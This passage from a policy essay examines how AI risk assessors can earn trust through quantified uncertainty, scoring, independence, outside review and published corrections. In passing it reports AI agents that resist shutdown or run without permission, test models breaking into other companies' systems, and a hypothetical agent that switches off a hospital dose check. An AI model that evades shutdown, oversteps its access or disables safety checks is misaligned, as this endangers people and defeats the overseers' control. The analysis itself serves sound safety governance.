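Opponents can exploit admitted doubt. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", and cigarette makers spent decades exaggerating the uncertainty about smoking. An authority can also damage trust by overstating uncertainty itself. In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), psychologists led by Robert Böhm at the University of Vienna studied 2,989 American adults. Those who read a text stressing uncertainty about vaccines, on a point where scientists broadly agree, became less willing to be vaccinated and, according to the University of Copenhagen (2026), trusted the health authority less. Böhm's advice, reported by LISAvienna,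 is to put any uncertainty in the context of the overall research and give a clear recommendation. An AI assessor who is unsure whether a model could help build a weapon should therefore also list what the tests have settled.

These experiments may make openness about AI look easier than it is. They used statistics that someone had measured or could have measured, but nobody can sample AI catastrophes. Much of the uncertainty about AI also comes from disagreement among experts, which is the kind of uncertainty people react to worst, according to Stedtnitz and colleagues.

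AI developers still mostly state risks in words. Anthropic's first report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, which METR (2025) reviewed, called the risk "very low but not negligible". Some readers might take that to mean a chance of one in 100, and others one in a million. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, defines such terms numerically, so that "extremely likely" means a chance above 95 per cent. Developers could define "very low" in the same way, even if the definition had to cover a wide range.

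### Keeping score

Numbers also allow other people to check an assessor's record. The usual tool is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. If f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the penalty is

(f − o)².

A forecaster who gave rain a 70 per cent chance gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The score is the average penalty over many forecasts, and lower is better. If the true chance of an event is p, the expected penalty is

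p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Forecasters cannot change p(1 − p), which reflects luck. The other part is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. The table gives the expected penalties for an event with a 10 per cent chance.

| Forecast | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

If each event has a 10 per cent chance of happening, an alarmist who always says 50 per cent will soon have a clearly worse Brier score than an accurate forecaster. But a complacent forecaster who always says zero will do only slightly worse. Over ten independent forecasts, there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the events happens, which would give the complacent forecaster a perfect score. Even after 100 forecasts, the complacent forecaster has about a 6 per cent chance of matching or beating the accurate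 one. If the true chance of each event is one in 1,000, the expected difference shrinks to one millionth of a point per forecast, which is too small to show in the number of forecasts any assessor will make.

Some forecasters prefer a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who called an event impossible that then happens. This penalizes complacency more heavily, but still only after the disaster has happened.

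Assessors of rare harms can build a track record by forecasting more common events. An AI company could forecast how many ways around its safeguards outsiders will find in the next three months, or whether its next model will cross a danger threshold. Rival assessors should answer the same questions, because anyone can get a good score by choosing easy ones. A bad record would be a strong reason to doubt an assessor's ability to judge the chance of a catastrophe, though a good one would not prove that ability.

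Weather forecasting shows that regular scoring can help make probability estimates reliable. American forecasters have published the chance of rain since the 1960s, and when they say 70 per cent, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. However, they learn within a day whether it rained, while AI assessors may wait years for an outcome. There is less evidence that good scores win public trust, though in an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, students deciding whether to salt roads followed advice more readily when it came with a probability.

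Outsiders such as Epoch AI have done most of the scoring of AI forecasts, and they have mainly scored forecasts of progress. The large developers' safety frameworks sort models into levels of danger but don't give probabilities that could be scored. METR came closer to a forecast that could be scored in May 2026, when it predicted that AI agents secretly running inside AI companies would become substantially harder to shut down within months. It tentatively planned to reassess this late in the year. A second study could show whether the agents had become harder to shut down, but people could still disagree about whether the change was substantial.

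### Separating assessors from promoters

An assessor who works for an organisation that promotes a technology has a reason to understate its risks, and scoring the assessor's estimates would take years to reveal this. Governments have sometimes responded by splitting an organisation in two. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974, partly because critics had complained for years that it both promoted and regulated reactors. The other reason was the oil crisis, which made politicians want an agency devoted to new sources of energy. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, and a separate body took over research and development.

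The split took time to have an effect. The new commission inherited the old one's regulatory staff and Rasmussen's study, which it praised in its first year. After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulators. But the new commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the study's summary in 1979, before the accident, whereas its predecessor had left an alarming estimate of accident deaths unpublished. The split plausibly made the withdrawal easier, though this is only one case. Britain made a similar change after BSE, when it gave responsibility for food safety to the Food Standards Agency.

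AI companies cannot completely separate safety assessment from product development, because their own staff know the models best. They can have safety assessors report to the board instead of to the managers who want to launch a product. Even then, the assessors hold shares or draw salaries that depend on the company's success.

Government institutes have a milder version of the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a department that also tries to attract AI investment. The American testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. The department renamed the centre in 2025 and told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. An institute with that task may still test models honestly, but foreign governments have a reason to discount its findings when it clears an American model or criticises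 a Chinese one. Letting such institutes publish results without a minister's approval would have few drawbacks and would remove part of the doubt.

### Reviews by outsiders

A separate assessor can still make mistakes, as the IPCC did. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) recounts that the panel's 2007 report wrongly said Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The mistake became news in early 2010, soon after someone released climate scientists' private emails, and polls in Britain and the United States showed falling confidence in climate science. In March the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine how the panel worked.

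The review that followed, the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), took just under four months. The council chose 12 experts from several countries and disciplines and put an economist, Harold Shapiro, in charge. The group obtained the IPCC's internal documents, posted a public questionnaire and heard from more than 400 people, including John Christy, a well-known critic of climate forecasts. Twelve other experts then critiqued the draft.

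Shapiro's committee considered the IPCC successful overall but found serious faults. One part of the 2007 report assigned "high confidence" to some claims that had little evidence behind them and to others so vague that they were hard to refute. The committee also criticised the IPCC for having no published criteria for choosing its authors. The committee did not re-examine the science, but a Dutch government agency had already checked much of it and found that the main conclusions stood.

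The council worked under a $950,000 contract with the UN Environment Programme, one of the IPCC's two parent bodies. The other, the World Meteorological Organization, also contributed money, as did seven governments. The academies chose the reviewers and decided when the report was ready to publish, and their reputations were worth far more to them than the contract, so the funding was less of a conflict of interest than it looks. By 2011 the IPCC had adopted many of the recommendations, including an executive committee and a policy on conflicts of interest. It is hard to tell whether this won back any public trust, because so much else was affecting opinion about the climate.

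METR has done the most comparable work in AI. It received unredacted versions of Anthropic's risk reports to review, so it could judge whether the company had good reasons for its redactions. In March 2026 METR (2026) published its disagreements with a report on Claude Opus 4.6, including several weaknesses in its reasoning. Anthropic was revising the report at the same time, so METR (2026) reviewed two versions and explained the differences. Two months later METR (2026) did the same for Anthropic's argument about the risk of AI automating AI research. These reviews appear to have improved the reports, but METR was commenting on an argument that Anthropic had framed.

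METR's evaluators built their own argument about the risks in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave them access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not yet make themselves very hard to stop. The companies had no approval rights over the report.

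METR was frank about the arrangement's weaknesses. Any company could withdraw without the public knowing, even if its results were alarming. Companies could also remove non-public information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, and it acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such choices. These admissions make METR's account more believable, but they also show how much evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate.

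OpenAI allowed closer scrutiny after its test models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. But OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Air crash investigators, by contrast, have a legal right to examine the wreckage without the airline's consent.

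Refusing payment protects METR's independence but is hard to do on a large scale. Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for AI companies to pay into a common fund for independent assessments. Good evidence for this idea comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment, economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The economists made all the changes together, so nobody knows which mattered most. Under the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment.

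*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they have audited, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It also proposes grading audits on four levels, which would make it harder for a company to pass off a superficial audit as a thorough one. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Brundage runs an institute that promotes AI audits, so he has an interest in seeing the proposal adopted.

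Audits can easily become a formality. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders meant to keep the company to its mission, may ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not asked for a review of the report published in August. A minister who wants to know whether audits matter could ask a company which launches it has delayed, or which claims it has changed, because of an audit.

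### The power to stop

Even an excellent reviewer may have no power to act on a finding. Such power seems to have mattered to the students in Slovic's study, who judged how news about an imaginary nuclear plant would affect their trust. Most good news barely raised it. The exception was news that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had legal authority to close the plant if they thought it unsafe. For this, 38.4 per cent of the students rated the increase in trust 6 or 7 out of 7, about twice as many as for news that the plant's neighbours were unusually healthy.

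Such a board gives people a reason to feel safer even if they doubt the managers' honesty, because the managers no longer make the final decision. Having one also shows that the managers expect to pass inspection. But students rating one sentence about the board did not have to consider how it would work. Its members would need experts to interpret the plant's data, so people would again have to decide whom to believe. The board might stop reassuring people if it never closed anything, and it would do harm if it closed the plant over a rumour.

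In 2026, METR and other private evaluators could publish a warning about an AI model but could not keep the model off the market. A committee of OpenAI's board can delay a release, and Anthropic's trust can choose directors. Either might stop a dangerous launch, but neither answers to the public. The European Commission has the legal power to restrict a model, and the American government has shown that it can do so without a clear law. Because a government can use this power for political ends, the power best protects the credibility of risk assessments if officials must publish their technical reasons and a court can review them.

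### Publishing errors, dissent and conditions

Critics faulted the IPCC for responding slowly to reports of errors, partly because the full panel made all its major decisions at an annual meeting. Shapiro's committee recommended an executive committee that could approve small corrections at any time. AI companies should find corrections easier, since they can change a web page in minutes, but they need someone whose job is to look for errors in a risk assessment after the model launches, when most of the staff have moved on to the next one.

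In September 2026 Anthropic corrected its account of several incidents in which its models had broken into other systems. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, the company's July explanation had relied on what the model, Claude, wrote about its own beliefs. Anthropic admitted that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It reran the incidents, examined activity inside the model, and attributed the behavior partly to a reckless persistence in finishing tasks. The correction made the company look worse, and outsiders would have struggled to find the mistake without access to the model. The correction is therefore better evidence of honesty than the original disclosure of the break-ins. White and Eiser's experiments, in which openly admitted errors reduced trust much less than concealed ones, suggest that making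 the correction was also prudent.

A company could include in its system card a short statement from any assessor who disagreed with the risk assessment's conclusion, anonymously if the assessor prefers. Publishing dissent is a hard choice because people react badly to disagreement among experts. But if a company hides an assessor's objection and the model then causes harm, the objection is likely to come out in court or in the press.

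The International AI Safety Report, the closest thing AI has to the IPCC's assessments, describes disagreements among researchers openly. More than 100 experts contribute to it under Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by about 30 countries. The experts have the final say over its contents, whereas governments must approve the IPCC's summaries. The report also avoids recommending policies. Shapiro's committee warned that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility", and Bengio created that risk for the AI report in October 2026 when he appealed for safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. He may well be right about the companies, but one that dislikes the report's findings can now say that its chairman is a campaigner. The committee recommended that the IPCC adopt rules on who speaks for it and how.

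Assessors can also announce in advance what would change their minds. If British officials had said in 1989 that a case of BSE in a cat would undermine their comparison with scrapie, they could hardly have kept calling beef perfectly safe after vets found one in 1990. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, a rating that assumes a model has no internet access would expire on the day the company connected the model to the internet.

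The capability thresholds in company safety frameworks are conditions of this kind, but the companies can rewrite them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly, which is more honest than quietly ignoring the rule, but customers still cannot treat the requirements as fixed.

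Full openness would sometimes help attackers, for instance if an evaluator published the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Canada's AI safety institute recommends explaining an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding such details, according to a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Companies can abuse this exception, because almost anything embarrassing about a model can also be described as sensitive. METR states whether redactions affected its conclusions, which is a useful check if the reader trusts METR.

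### A bad statement and a better one

Imagine the software maintenance agent described earlier, which did 3,000 simulated jobs without a serious violation and then, in a hospital, switched off a check on dangerous doses. Its maker might have announced it like this:

> Our new agent has passed the most rigorous safety testing in our history. Experts found no evidence of serious risk, and we rate the overall risk as low. Customers can deploy it with confidence.

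Every sentence could be true, but none would help a hospital decide whether to use the agent. "No evidence" could describe three tests or three million, and nobody could later show that "low" had been wrong. A better version would be longer:

> In 3,000 simulated jobs, the agent never seriously exceeded its instructions. If real jobs are similar, it probably does so in fewer than one job in 1,000. At 50,000 jobs a day, that could mean up to 50 violations daily. Our best estimate is five, and we will publish the actual number every month. The agent may behave better in tests than in real use. We have not tested it on medical software, and customers should not use it for that. One of our six assessors thinks a person should approve every change the agent makes, and her reasons are in the appendix. An outside evaluator, whom we did not choose or pay, saw all our results and has published a review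 that we had no right to alter. We will suspend the agent if it disables a safety check even once, if we count more than 50 violations in a day, or if the evaluator orders us to.
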